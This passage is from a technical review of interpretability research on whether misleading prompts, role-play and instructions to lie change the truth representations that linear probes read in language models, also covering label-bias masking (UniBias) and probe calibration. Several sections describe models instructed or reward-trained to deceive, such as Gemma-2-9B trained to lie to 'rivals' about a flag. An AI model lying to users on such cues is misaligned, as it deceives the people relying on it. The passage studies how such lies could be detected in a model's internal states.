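Lampinen and colleagues found that factuality becomes reliably decodable about a third of the way through the network, and that the conversation's effect is already present there. The effect stays fairly constant through the later layers. If late layers were overriding a correct judgment, the factuality direction should instead rank the answers correctly in the middle layers and incorrectly later. Where the probe works, it finds no correct ranking for later layers to override, though a correct judgment could still exist in earlier layers in a form the probe cannot detect.

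Both conversations were scripts that the researchers inserted as if Gemma had written its replies. When they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the representations reversed in a similar way. In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma's factuality scores swing back and forth depending on whose turn it is. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the scores moved part of the way back.

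Openly fictional material had much less effect. Gemma's factuality scores hardly changed when its side of the conversation contained a story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma changed them more, but still much less than the conversations did. False content in the prompt is therefore not enough to cause a reversal, and it matters whether the conversation presents the model as holding the false view.

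For this reason, Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the change as role-play, not as a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is still a problem for anyone who hopes to get the same reading of a statement from the truth direction under every prompt. If the direction represents what is true for the current character, the prompt can change the reading by changing the character.

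The conversation can also change the effect of an intervention. The researchers fitted a second direction on the model's internal states just before the answer and steered the model along it. In an empty prompt, this made Gemma more likely to answer Yes to the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made Gemma more likely to answer No. The consciousness conversation did not reverse the effect. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, was even less robust. The researchers kept the 70 of 100 runs that had at least 90% accuracy on general questions in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general questions.

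The reversals are weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version shows little change, possibly because it makes less use of a long context. Larger models might be more susceptible, but three sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, and the strongest commercial systems have not been tested. The study also covers only a few conversations. Because the researchers read the model's internal states after supplying an answer, they could not directly test whether the factuality direction influences Gemma's output.

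### Relevant and irrelevant context

A truth representation must respond to context to be of much use. If a prompt describes four children playing in water, a model should judge "The children are wet" to be more likely. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this response using truth probes in 7- and 13-billion-parameter models from two open families, Llama 2 and OLMo. They presented a hypothesis alone, after a relevant premise, and after premises that should make no difference.

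One of their probes, fitted on school science questions without any premises, reads layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When the prompt contained no premise, the probe gave the hypotheses an average probability of 0.50. A relevant premise raised the average to 0.78 for hypotheses that follow from it and lowered it to 0.24 for hypotheses that it contradicts. When the prompt called the same premise incorrect, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41. The probe's direction therefore responds to context, even though the researchers fitted it without any.

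Schouten and colleagues also looked for layers where a probe classifies hypotheses better than chance but is unaffected by the premises, and found none. Such a layer would contain the kind of context-free representation of truth that the readout and override accounts assume.

Part of the response was to context that has no bearing on the hypothesis. To measure this, they divided the change caused by an irrelevant premise by the change caused by the real one:

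error = |p(h after irrelevant text) − p(h alone)| / |p(h after the premise) − p(h alone)|

For the same Llama 2 probe, the average was 1.04 with random characters as the irrelevant text and 0.90 with an unrelated premise, so irrelevant text changed the probe's probabilities about as much as relevant text did. When the researchers included premises in the fitting data, the best layer's averages fell to 0.52 and 0.58. These scores ignore the direction of each change. Random characters may simply raise some probabilities and lower others, whereas a prompt-induced bias would push them consistently toward a wrong answer.

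The negated premises test whether the probes follow the prompt's assertion about a premise or the model's own estimate of whether it is true. If the model relied only on its own estimate, calling the premise correct or incorrect would make no difference. On the science questions, the probes mostly followed the prompt's assertion, and in OLMo's later layers they did so more in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. If this holds more generally, a false assertion in a prompt can change how the model represents the claims that depend on it.

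Schouten and colleagues tested for a causal role by shifting the states at the end of each premise toward "false" along the truth direction, in layers 8 to 14 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The probability of truth that the probe assigned fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that follow from the premise, and rose for contradicted hypotheses. The model therefore uses one statement's position along this direction to place the next. The experiment does not show how much the model's answers would change, because it measured only the probe's output.

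### Rotated directions

Context might erase the difference between true and false claims in a truth representation, or only change the direction that encodes it. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the second kind of change in four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to write one completion supporting a statement and one refuting it, both with and without a passage of context. For each statement, the truth vector v is the state just before the true completion minus the state just before the false one. They measured the angle θ between the truth vectors with and without context, and their relative magnitude.

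The angle is close to 90 degrees in the early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral, it starts falling around layer 9 and is smallest near layer 15, but never reaches zero. When passages are written to contradict what models learned in training, the angle rises again in the later layers of three of the four models. In Llama's final layer, these passages rotated the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. They also multiplied its magnitude by 1.20, compared with 1.34 for passages that agree with the model's knowledge.

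A rotation like this can make a frozen probe fail without any loss of information. If context multiplies the length of the truth vector by r and rotates it by θ, the separation along the original direction changes by a factor of r · cos θ. With r = 1.2 and θ = 60 degrees, the separation falls to 0.6 of its original size. It becomes negative when θ passes 90 degrees.

However, the angle that Adarsh and colleagues report may not concern truth. For a true statement, v is the supporting state minus the refuting state, and for a false statement it is the reverse. Swapping the truth label reverses v both with and without context, so the angle between the two vectors and their relative magnitude would be the same even if every label were wrong. These measurements show how context changes the difference between the model's state when it is about to support a statement and its state when it is about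 to refute it, regardless of which response is correct.

### Deceptive instructions

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that tell a model to assess statements correctly, to assess them incorrectly (the deceptive prompt), or just to assess them (the neutral prompt). On simple affirmative statements, accuracy fell from 97% under the neutral prompt to 10% under the deceptive prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 98% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B, but Mistral-7B still scored 92% under the deceptive prompt.

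The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which represent an internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They averaged the features over all statements under each prompt. In Llama, the averages for the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those for the truthful and neutral prompts stayed close, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Long and colleagues interpret the divergence as a change in the model's internal truth axis.

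The averages do not support the view that the prompt changes the truth representation itself. They combine true and false statements, so adding the same offset to every internal state would also shift them. A feature that is active under the truthful prompt and inactive under the deceptive one may only mark which instruction the prompt contains.

Long and colleagues also fitted probes to predict the True or False answer that each prompt calls for. The probes worked well under all three prompts, and the researchers infer that the model preserves the facts and that later layers switch the answer. But they fitted a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the requested answer is always the reverse of the truth, so changing the sign of a probe for the requested answer turns it into a probe for the truth. The results show that truth remains decodable under each prompt, but not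 that it stays along the same direction.

### Truth and the intended answer

The main reply to the third account is that a truth probe may never have measured truth. Jayabahu (2026) argues this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. The system prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be either an ally or a rival, which makes four cases. The model should tell an ally the flag's value and tell a rival the opposite.

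| | The model should answer 1 | The model should answer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **The flag is 1** | Ally | Rival |
| **The flag is 0** | Rival | Ally |

A probe fitted only on conversations with allies has data from two of the four cells. In both, the flag equals the intended answer, so a score that follows the flag fits the data as well as a score that follows the answer.

With rivals, the two scores rank the cases in opposite orders, and the first has an AUC of 1 for the flag while the second has an AUC of 0. The labels for the flag and the intended answer are also opposites in these cases, so any score's AUCs for the two add up to 1. A probe that had learned the intended answer should therefore have an AUC far below 0.5 for the flag, so such a result does not show that the model has lost the truth.

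Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival in the test about the value of a flag, which was either 0 or 1. Each prompt assigned two new letters to these values to keep the intended answer separate from the output token. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally conversations and tested on rival conversations had an average AUC of 0.006 for the flag's value and 0.994 for the intended answer. A probe fitted on both ally and rival conversations, with the flag's value as the label, reached an AUC of 1.000 on the same internal states.

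Mixed fitting helps because it makes the two labels disagree. A linear probe also can't determine the flag's value by adding signals for the intended answer and the type of user. Suppose it adds *a* for an answer of 1 and subtracts *a* for an answer of 0, then adds *b* for an ally and subtracts *b* for a rival. The two cells where the flag is 1 score *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, and the two where it is 0 score *a* − *b* and −*a* + *b*. Both pairs average zero, so no threshold can separate them. A linear probe that succeeds in all four cells must therefore be using something else, such as the flag's value.

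The mixed probe had about twice as many examples as the ally probe, including labelled lies, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The mixed probe may also be detecting a copy of the flag's value, which the prompt states. When models had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe in Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This suggests the probe was detecting a computed result, but that model was following an instruction to lie. Jayabahu also tried using rewards to train models to lie selectively about an inferred value, but all of these attempts failed.

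The mixed probe also does not show which information the model uses. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The information was present at the final layer, but it may have had no influence there.

### Frozen and refitted probes

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between prompts. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals and used one of them to fit a reference probe on ally conversations. Applied unchanged to the other 14 versions, this probe gave AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival conversations. Probes refitted on each version's ally conversations gave AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000, which could suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both classified every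 held-out ally conversation correctly. Both probes were applied to the same internal states, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from the fitting.

A frozen probe can also miss information that a model still represents. Jayabahu fitted mixed probes on the task with a stated flag and applied them to the task with an inferred one. In one model, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. The information was still present, but along a different direction. A frozen probe tests whether the original direction still works, while a refitted probe tests whether the information can be decoded along any direction.

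| Probe | Question it answers | What a low AUC can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted once, then frozen | Does the old direction still separate true from false? | The information is gone or lies along another direction, or the probe never measured truth |
| Refitted under each prompt, only on truthful answers | What does a probe learn from the truthful cases under this prompt? | It may have learned the intended answer |
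| Fitted with truth labels on truthful and false answers together | Does any one direction separate true from false in both cases? | No linear direction does, or there is too little data |

Joswin and colleagues tested questions that the model answered correctly without an authority's hint, so their probes may have detected the model's intended answer from the start, rather than the truth. This further weakens their evidence that the hint erases the correct answer.

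### Whether the objection applies to the Gemma conversations

The objection explains the first opposite-day reversal, as Lampinen and colleagues had suspected. It explains the reversals in the later conversations less easily, because by then the researchers had fitted the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. Together, these prompts fill all four cells of the table, so the probe could not have succeeded by detecting the intended answer alone.

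However, mixed fitting can distinguish two properties only if their labels differ in some of the chosen contexts. On opposite day, the speaker still accepts that sound cannot travel through a vacuum and merely says the opposite, so "true" and "true according to the speaker" have the same labels throughout the fitting data. The labels would differ only when the speaker holds a false view, as in the chakra conversation. A probe that had learned what the current speaker accepts would therefore give the results that Lampinen and colleagues report: scores for general facts would stay the same, scores for claims about chakras would reverse, and scores would alternate between two debaters.

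A stricter test would fit a probe with truth labels in several role-playing conversations and apply it to others on new topics. Success would show that a direction for truth exists alongside the one that follows the role. Lampinen and colleagues used the target conversations to choose the layer but not to fit the direction, so their results don't show whether such a direction exists. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarises a hypothesis that truth has several directions, ranging from general ones to ones specific to a domain. If so, a direction fitted on general facts could reverse on claims about chakras while a more specific one still separated the true claims from the false ones.

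The reversals show that a direction can pass a demanding test, tracking truth whether or not the model is answering in reverse, and still fail in another conversation. They do not establish that Gemma no longer represents which claims about chakras are true, since that information may have moved to a new direction. But a moved signal is almost as useless as a lost one to anyone trying to recover the right answer under an unfamiliar prompt, because they have no labels for finding the new direction.

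### Lying on request, role-play and prompt bias

A model needs some signal of the right answer to lie reliably on request or to flip its answers consistently, so an instruction to lie is the least likely kind of prompt to destroy that signal. If a probe's output reverses under such an instruction, the probe is more likely to be tracking the intended answer than detecting a change in how the model represents truth. This reasoning applies to the opposite-day prompt, the deceptive instructions, Jayabahu's game, and the models that Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned to err when a certain name appears.

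A model can play a character without working out the truth, by answering directly from the character's point of view. Even so, role-play does not always reverse the truth signal. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B adopt 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They compared false claims the persona would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that the persona would have rejected.

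A system prompt alone made the model identify as the persona in every test, but truth probes showed only small changes. The falsehoods each of the 15 personas believed scored higher relative to other falsehoods. Fine-tuning on in-character answers changed the scores little more. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, it raised the score of the persona's false beliefs by 0.05, to 0.43. Statements that were true and accepted in the persona's time scored 0.86.

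Sturgeon and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as the one in the Gemma conversations, but much smaller. One possible reason is that a persona prompt only implies the false beliefs, whereas the model's own earlier replies in the chakra conversation state them at length. The measurements also differ, since Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored isolated statements in the user's part of the conversation, while Lampinen and colleagues compared two answers to a question about what had just been said. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they scored the statements as the model's own words.

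None of these experiments with lies and personas tests a wrong suggestion from a user, which neither asks the model to lie nor assigns it a role. The closest evidence is Schouten and colleagues' finding about premises, which, like suggestions, are assertions in the prompt. Their probes mostly responded to premises as if they were true. But those premises were relevant to the hypotheses, and whether a model should revise its judgment in response to what a prompt asserts is a separate question. To find out whether a suggestion changes the truth representation, researchers would need to fit a probe with truth labels on both questions where the model gives in and questions where it resists, then test it on new questions where the model gives in. Fitting the probe on both kinds of question would separate the truth from the model's answer.

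## What removing attention heads and feed-forward components shows about the source of label bias

Another way to look for the source of a bias is to switch off parts of the model. In the case of label bias, most of the components that researchers switch off add roughly the same amount to the margin for every input, so removing them has much the same effect as moving a threshold. If a model stops favouring the word "positive" once a few attention heads are removed, this therefore doesn't show that its internal representations were biased.

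### How UniBias chooses what to remove

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) try to remove label bias by switching off the components that produce it, without further training. A feed-forward component consists of thousands of units, each with a fixed output vector and a coefficient that depends on the input. The component's output is the sum of these vectors, weighted by their coefficients. *UniBias* treats each vector and each attention head as a separate candidate for removal.

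The method first multiplies each candidate's output by the unembedding matrix and keeps only the logits of the label words, such as "positive" and "negative". It then flags a candidate if its label logits have a high sum and favour some labels over others, and if its contribution hardly changes from one input to the next. A high sum indicates that the candidate is relevant to the choice of label.

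For a feed-forward vector, the last test divides the coefficient's standard deviation by its mean. If the coefficient has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 0.05, so the vector contributes almost the same amount to every input. For an attention head, the test computes this ratio for each label logit the head produces at the prompt's last position, then averages the ratios.

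The formula for the second test cannot be right as printed. It adds up each label's deviation from the average label logit, and deviations from a mean always sum to zero. With logits of 3 and 1, for example, the mean is 2 and the deviations are +1 and −1. The researchers also use this function to choose the thresholds for the tests, so the search would be trying to minimise a value that is always zero. They presumably used absolute or squared deviations, which would do what they describe.

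Zhou and colleagues choose the thresholds by grid search. For each combination, they measure the average label logits on a support set of 20 training examples per class, and they keep the combination that makes these averages most equal. They use the correct labels only to balance the classes, and about twice as many unlabelled examples work equally well if the dataset is balanced. On the film reviews of the SST-2 dataset, 80 combinations of thresholds for the feed-forward vectors produced only four different sets of vectors. After the search, the method sets the flagged heads and coefficients to zero for all test inputs.

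### What the masks change

Zhou and colleagues tested UniBias mainly on two Llama-2 models and 12 datasets, which cover tasks such as sentiment, news topics, textual entailment and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained one correct example per class, and they repeated every test with five different sets of examples. They compared UniBias with three methods that correct only the output probabilities, including contextual calibration, which uses content-free inputs.

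| Method | Llama-2 7B, average accuracy (%) | Llama-2 13B, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.07 | 72.54 |
| Contextual calibration | 68.49 | 73.06 |
| Domain-context calibration | 68.70 | 72.08 |
| Prototypical calibration | 66.81 | 72.56 |
| UniBias, feed-forward vectors only | 68.39 | – |
| UniBias, attention heads only | 69.69 | – |
| UniBias, both | 70.46 | 75.51 |

With each model, UniBias had the best or tied-for-best accuracy on 8 of the 12 datasets. In the 7B model, three datasets account for more than half of the improvement, with gains of about seven or eight points each. In the 13B model, accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose by only 0.02 points, while accuracy on COPA, a 100-question test of causal reasoning, rose from 67.5% to 83.2%.

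UniBias also made the 7B model less sensitive to the prompt. Changing the examples, their order or the format moved accuracy by 8 to 26 points without UniBias, depending on the kind of change, and by less than 4 points with it. Two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, also improved, with GPT2-XL gaining more than 20 points on SST-2.

Zhou and colleagues do not compare these masks with masks of randomly chosen components, a comparison that Halawi and colleagues made for their false induction heads. A suitable control would be to draw random sets of heads and vectors from the same layers, apply the same search for balanced label scores, and keep the most balanced set. If that set worked as well as UniBias, the three tests would be contributing little, and the gain would come from balancing the scores.

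### Why removing a constant resembles moving a threshold

Since the final margin is approximately a sum of contributions, one component k can be separated from the rest:

m(x) = c_k(x) + r(x)

Here x is the input, c_k(x) is the component's contribution to the margin and r(x) is the rest of the margin. If c_k(x) is the same number c for every input, masking the component subtracts c from the margin m(x). A calibration method does the same thing at the output, and this subtraction leaves the AUC unchanged.

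The three claims from the introduction have neutral log-odds of 2.20, 0.85 and −0.85, which fall to 0.20, −1.15 and −2.85 under an offset of −2. If one head contributes −1.5 of this offset and one feed-forward vector contributes the remaining −0.5, masking the head alone raises the log-odds to 1.70, 0.35 and −1.35, which restores all three answers. Moving the threshold from 0 to −1.5 gives the same answers without changing the model.

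An offset that is not already in the residual stream's starting vector must come from some component. Finding a component that contributes to it shows where the offset comes from, but is not evidence against the readout account, which also requires such components. To show that a prompt had biased the representation of truth, researchers would have to measure that representation, for instance by testing whether the mask changes how a frozen truth probe ranks the claims.

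Some of the UniBias results fit this reading well. On SST-2, masking only feed-forward vectors raised the 7B model's accuracy from 87.22% to 94.17%, and masking only heads raised it to 94.22%. The two masks share no components but give almost the same accuracy, and using both adds only about 0.3 points. Domain-context calibration, which changes nothing inside the model, reaches 94.15%. If all these methods remove the same offset, they should reach about the same accuracy, because each is limited by how well the model ranks the reviews.

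The average advantage of UniBias over the output methods is harder to interpret, because part of it may come from a better estimate of the offset. The grid search looks for components whose removal equalises the average label scores on real, balanced inputs. With two labels, this means bringing the mean margin as close to zero as the available masks allow. Batch calibration, which was not included in the comparison, does this directly by subtracting the mean margin. But real inputs alone don't guarantee an improvement. Prototypical calibration had 200 training examples per class and still scored slightly lower on average than the uncorrected 7B model, although it fits several parameters iteratively rather than simply subtracting a mean.

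The output methods also fail on different datasets. The best of the three on each dataset averages 70.1% for the 7B model and 74.7% for the 13B model, against 70.5% and 75.5% for UniBias. This comparison favors calibration because the best method is chosen after seeing the results, but it still suggests that changes at the output could achieve most of what the masks achieve. Comparing the AUC with and without the masks would show how much of the remaining difference comes from better ranking, but Zhou and colleagues report only accuracy.

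Masking and subtracting are only approximately equivalent, for two reasons. First, nonlinear later layers read the output of a head in the middle of the network, so removing even a constant vector can affect some inputs more than others. Second, the test for constancy looks at each label's logit separately. Suppose that a head's logits for two labels average 10 and 9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each standard deviation is about 5% of the mean, so the head looks constant. But if one logit rises by as much as the other falls, the head's contribution to the margin averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that variation may depend on the content. Feed-forward vectors do not have the second problem, because their contribution to the margin is proportional to the coefficient that the test measures.

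Methods that remove a direction and leave the components in place raise a similar question. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* builds demonstrations of simple rules, such as an association between the first option and the correct answer, and uses them to find directions of bias inside the model. Steering along these directions made performance vary less when the prompt changed. If the states for all questions lie at about the same point along such a direction, removing it again shifts them all by about the same amount.

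### Heads that depend on the content

Zhou and colleagues also examined individual heads, and two in layer 16 of the 7B model illustrate the difference between an offset and a content-dependent contribution. The researchers gave the model one positive and one negative example review, followed by 40 test reviews, half of each kind. Head 29 consistently attended much more to the label of the last example, regardless of the test review, even when the researchers swapped the two examples. This is a plausible source of recency bias, and for any given prompt it adds roughly the same offset to the prediction for every review.

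Head 19 gave the two examples nearly equal attention on average, but for an individual review it usually attended more to the example with the matching sentiment. This pattern alone was enough to classify 35 of the 40 reviews correctly, so removing such a head could damage the ranking.

False induction heads are harmful because of this same sensitivity to content. In the content-dependent case from the introduction, the misleading prompt changed the log-odds of the three claims by −3.20, 0 and +1.85. If a single head caused all three changes, masking it would restore the original ranking, which adjusting a threshold cannot do. But UniBias would not select this head, because its contribution varies too much. The method is designed to find offset biases, so its success provides little evidence about false demonstrations or wrong suggestions.

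Masking also has an advantage over a threshold when the offset changes with the prompt. Head 29 pushes toward the label of the last example, so a threshold fitted to one order of the examples would be wrong for an order that ends with the other label. Masking the head removes the push in both cases, and would work even if every question came with its own examples.

This advantage appears when one mask is used for several tasks. Zhou and colleagues switched off eight heads that UniBias had often flagged in the 7B model, including head 29. Across six datasets with labels as different as "positive", "yes" and "A", average accuracy rose from 70.84% to 73.98%, compared with 74.84% for masks chosen separately for each task and prompt. A fixed list of label offsets could not work across such different labels. The same eight heads therefore seem to help produce the offsets under different prompts.

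The evidence on built-in label preferences is weaker. The researchers summed the label logits of all the feed-forward vectors that strongly promote a label word, ignoring the input. The sum was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model also predicted "positive" more often. The gap was larger for "good" and "bad", and the sum was higher for "disappointed" than for "satisfied". The model's predictions shifted in the same direction in both cases. But the test covered only three pairs of words, and the sum doesn't account for how active each vector is when the model reads a review.

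### Preferences for a letter and for a position

Zhou and colleagues found signs that Llama-2 7B has both a letter preference and a position preference in multiple-choice questions. Some feed-forward vectors favour A, and an attention head favours the first option even when the order of the options changes.

Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt to separate a preference for certain letters from a preference for certain positions. For each letter, they calculated the share of questions the model gets right when that letter is correct. They measured bias as the standard deviation of these shares, which is zero if the model treats all the letters alike. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might stand beside the first option, lowered it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer lowered it to 1.0, while accuracy hardly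 changed (from 67.2% to 66.7%). Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters.

Results were less consistent in other models. Removing the letters left little bias in Llama-13B but a pronounced bias in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. In the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, it slightly increased the bias on two of the three benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two preferences may have partly cancelled each other out. If so, masking only the components behind one preference could make the model's answers more lopsided, even though each of those components would count as biased on its own.

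The letter offset can also be estimated without examining the model's internals or using an empty input. For example, suppose a question has two options, and the margin of A over B is 2.5 in one order and 0.5 when the texts are swapped. The model answers A both times. If the margin is a fixed preference for A plus or minus a judgment about the texts, the preference is half the sum, 1.5, and the judgment is half the difference, 1.0. Subtracting 1.5 gives margins of 1.0 and −1.0, so the model now picks the same text in both orders. With more options, Zheng and colleagues rotate the texts so that each appears beside each letter once. They estimate the preference on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply that estimate to the rest.

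This estimate combines the effects of letter and position, because A always labels the first option. That is not a problem for correcting the answers, but the method assumes that the order of the options does not affect how the model judges their texts.

### The preference for option A in GPT-2

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, traced the preference for option A in the four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They used only questions for which A is wrong. On the ARC science benchmark, GPT-2 Large chose A 97.6% of the time and GPT-2 Small 54.6%.

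Li and Gao applied the readout to the output of each feed-forward layer and compared the logit of A with that of the correct letter. The layers that favoured A most were close to the end of the network, such as layer 34 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, counting from 0. The last one or two layers favoured the correct letter, but too weakly to cancel what earlier layers had added. One vector in layer 34 promotes tokens such as "A" and "An", and they identified it as a source of the bias on all five datasets. The bias also appeared when they filled the questions with random characters or random words, especially in the two largest models. These results are good evidence for an offset that arises late and does not depend on the content of the question.

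The effects of their repair are less informative. They edit a feed-forward vector v with the formula

v_new = v − λ₁ · w(A) + λ₂ · w(correct letter)

where w is a letter's readout vector, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 8. The first change weakens the preference for A. The second, which is eight times as strong, pushes the model toward the correct letter, so the person making the edit has to know the answer. After one such edit, GPT-2 Small scores 100% on ARC. A model of this size has not suddenly learned science, and the score shows only that the push was strong enough. For one vector in GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on ARC fell from 57% to 43% and then to 29% as λ₂ went from 8 to 7 to 6. Li and Gao tried values down to 2, so every version contained some of the answer. An edit that only subtracted w(A) would have tested whether a correct ranking lay behind the bias.

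They also tried to correct biased heads by swapping the attention on A with the attention on the correct letter. This method also requires knowing the correct answer, and it rarely worked. In GPT-2 XL it corrected the answers to at most about 3% of the ARC questions, which suggests that the feed-forward vectors matter more for this bias than the individual heads they edited.

One of the five tasks does show that the multiple-choice format hides an ability the models have. The task is to complete a sentence such as "Lisa and Rachel went to the garden, and Lisa gave a bone to" with the right name, which GPT-2 models usually do. When the names were given as options, GPT-2 Medium chose the wrong option, A, 97.4% of the time. This does not establish that its scores for the letters A and B still rank the answers correctly, because the model may also fail to connect the right name with its letter,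 and removing the offset would not fix that.

### What an audit of social-bias heads adds

Researchers also mask heads to reduce social bias, meaning unfair treatment of groups of people. *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, and *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) reproduces it on a smaller scale in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The model is asked, for instance, whether men or women are more trustworthy, and answers either immediately or after reasoning. An answer counts as unfair if the model picks a group and as fair if it declines to pick. The method scores each head separately on the unfair and the fair answers, then masks the heads that score highly only on the unfair ones.

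Answer length did not explain the scores, though Alam first found that it might. In Qwen, a map of the heads based on length alone correlated at −0.95 with the map based on fairness. But when he asked the same 60 questions with four prompts, two of which explicitly requested long or short answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score among the short answers. Across all four prompts, which prompt he used explained 64% of the variation. Under the short-answer prompt, whether an answer was unfair matched whether it named a group in 59 of 60 cases, so the score could not distinguish unfairness from naming a group.

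Masking the sets that the method selected did not make the models fairer either, apart from one apparent improvement in Llama, which Alam excluded because 31% of the masked model's answers could not be classified. In Qwen, 76% of answers were unfair without a mask, and between 64% and 100% were unfair when random heads from the same layers were masked, so a single random mask would have been a poor baseline.

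Alam notes that social bias and the label bias in UniBias have only the word "bias" in common. His main objection does not directly apply to UniBias, which looks for components that stay constant across inputs in the same prompt format and does not contrast fair and unfair answers written under different prompts. UniBias also selects masks for balance and then evaluates them by accuracy, whereas the social-bias method uses the same fairness labels for selection and evaluation. A mask that broke the model could balance the labels, but accuracy would then tend toward chance.

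Two of Alam's controls would still be useful for label bias. The first is a set of ten random masks, each with the same number of heads from the same layers as the selected mask. The second is a mask that should have a known effect. Alam masked the heads that scored highly only on fair answers, and the models became less likely to decline, which showed that his setup could detect an effect. In UniBias, the equivalent would be masking content-sensitive heads such as head 19. If the offset account is right, this should lower the AUC, while masking the constant components should change accuracy but barely change the AUC.

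## Whether what survives is an unbiased credence

A truth signal can survive a misleading prompt without being an unbiased credence, or degree of belief. Most evidence for such signals consists of accuracies and AUCs, which show that true claims tend to score above false ones. An unbiased credence must also have the right size, so about nine in ten claims with a credence of 0.9 should be true, and a prompt with no bearing on a claim should leave its credence unchanged.

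### Ranking and calibration

Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 rank the three claims from the introduction exactly as credences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 do. The AUC is 1 in both cases, but the first three scores, read as credences, express almost no confidence either way. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 or 0), is 0.063 for the spread-out credences and 0.243 for the compressed ones. Lower is better, and a constant credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. A misleading prompt could therefore remove nearly all of a model's confidence without changing its AUC.

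The Brier score also depends on the ranking. Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. It sorts claims into bins by probability and compares each bin's average probability with the share of its claims that are true. If the claims in a bin average 0.8 and 60% of them are true, that bin's error is 0.2.

Most studies of probes under misleading prompts report neither measure, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report both in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted four kinds of probe to simple factual statements such as "The salmon is a fish" and applied them to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Each question appeared once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. The prompt contained no examples, five correct examples, or two correct examples followed by three wrong ones. The probes performed almost the same with the wrong examples as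 with only correct ones.

But Bao and colleagues do not report the model's own answers, so it is unclear whether the wrong examples misled it. Gupta and colleagues found that wrong examples hardly ever swayed the base version of this model. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, adding examples usually made the probes more accurate but not better calibrated. On two datasets with passages to read, the logistic-regression probe's calibration got worse as its accuracy improved, which Bao and colleagues suspect was due to overconfidence.

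They also used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions, of which 55.3% were correct. Of the answers the probe rated above 0.5, 64.1% were correct, which implies that about 20% of the rest were. These figures don't show whether the probe is calibrated, because a probe that gave every accepted answer a probability of 0.99 could also produce them. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) also measures the calibration error of probes, but in models fine-tuned on wrong answers rather than models given misleading prompts.

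### The same claims under different prompts

A model can be well calibrated under every prompt even if its credences in individual claims change between prompts. If a prompt lowers the credence in one true claim from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises the credence in another from 0.7 to 0.9, the AUC, Brier score and calibration error stay the same. To detect such a change, researchers have to compare each claim's credence across prompts.

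Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested 16 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems. They varied the phrasing, format, context or language of each question without changing its correct answer, and recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer.

Most of the movement was common to all items. For each kind of change, the researchers fitted one transformation (a shift, a rotation and a rescaling) on some items, and it removed 93% to 96% of the squared movement in others. A shared rotation, unlike an offset, can make a frozen probe fail, so this result does not by itself favour the readout account.

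For facts in Qwen2.5-7B, the average stability score corresponds to a remaining movement of roughly one and a half times the typical distance between two different facts of the same type. Of the items that the instruction-tuned version of this model first answered correctly, it still answered 83.8% of the more stable ones correctly after a further kind of change, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

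These prompts were not designed to mislead, and the distance between two states does not measure a difference in credence. A state can move far in directions that a truth probe ignores, or move slightly along the truth direction and reverse a close judgment. The remaining movement also only slightly improved predictions of which answers would change. Adding it to a classifier that already used the model, the type of fact and the kind of change as inputs raised the AUC by 1.2 points.

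### What a probe's probability measures

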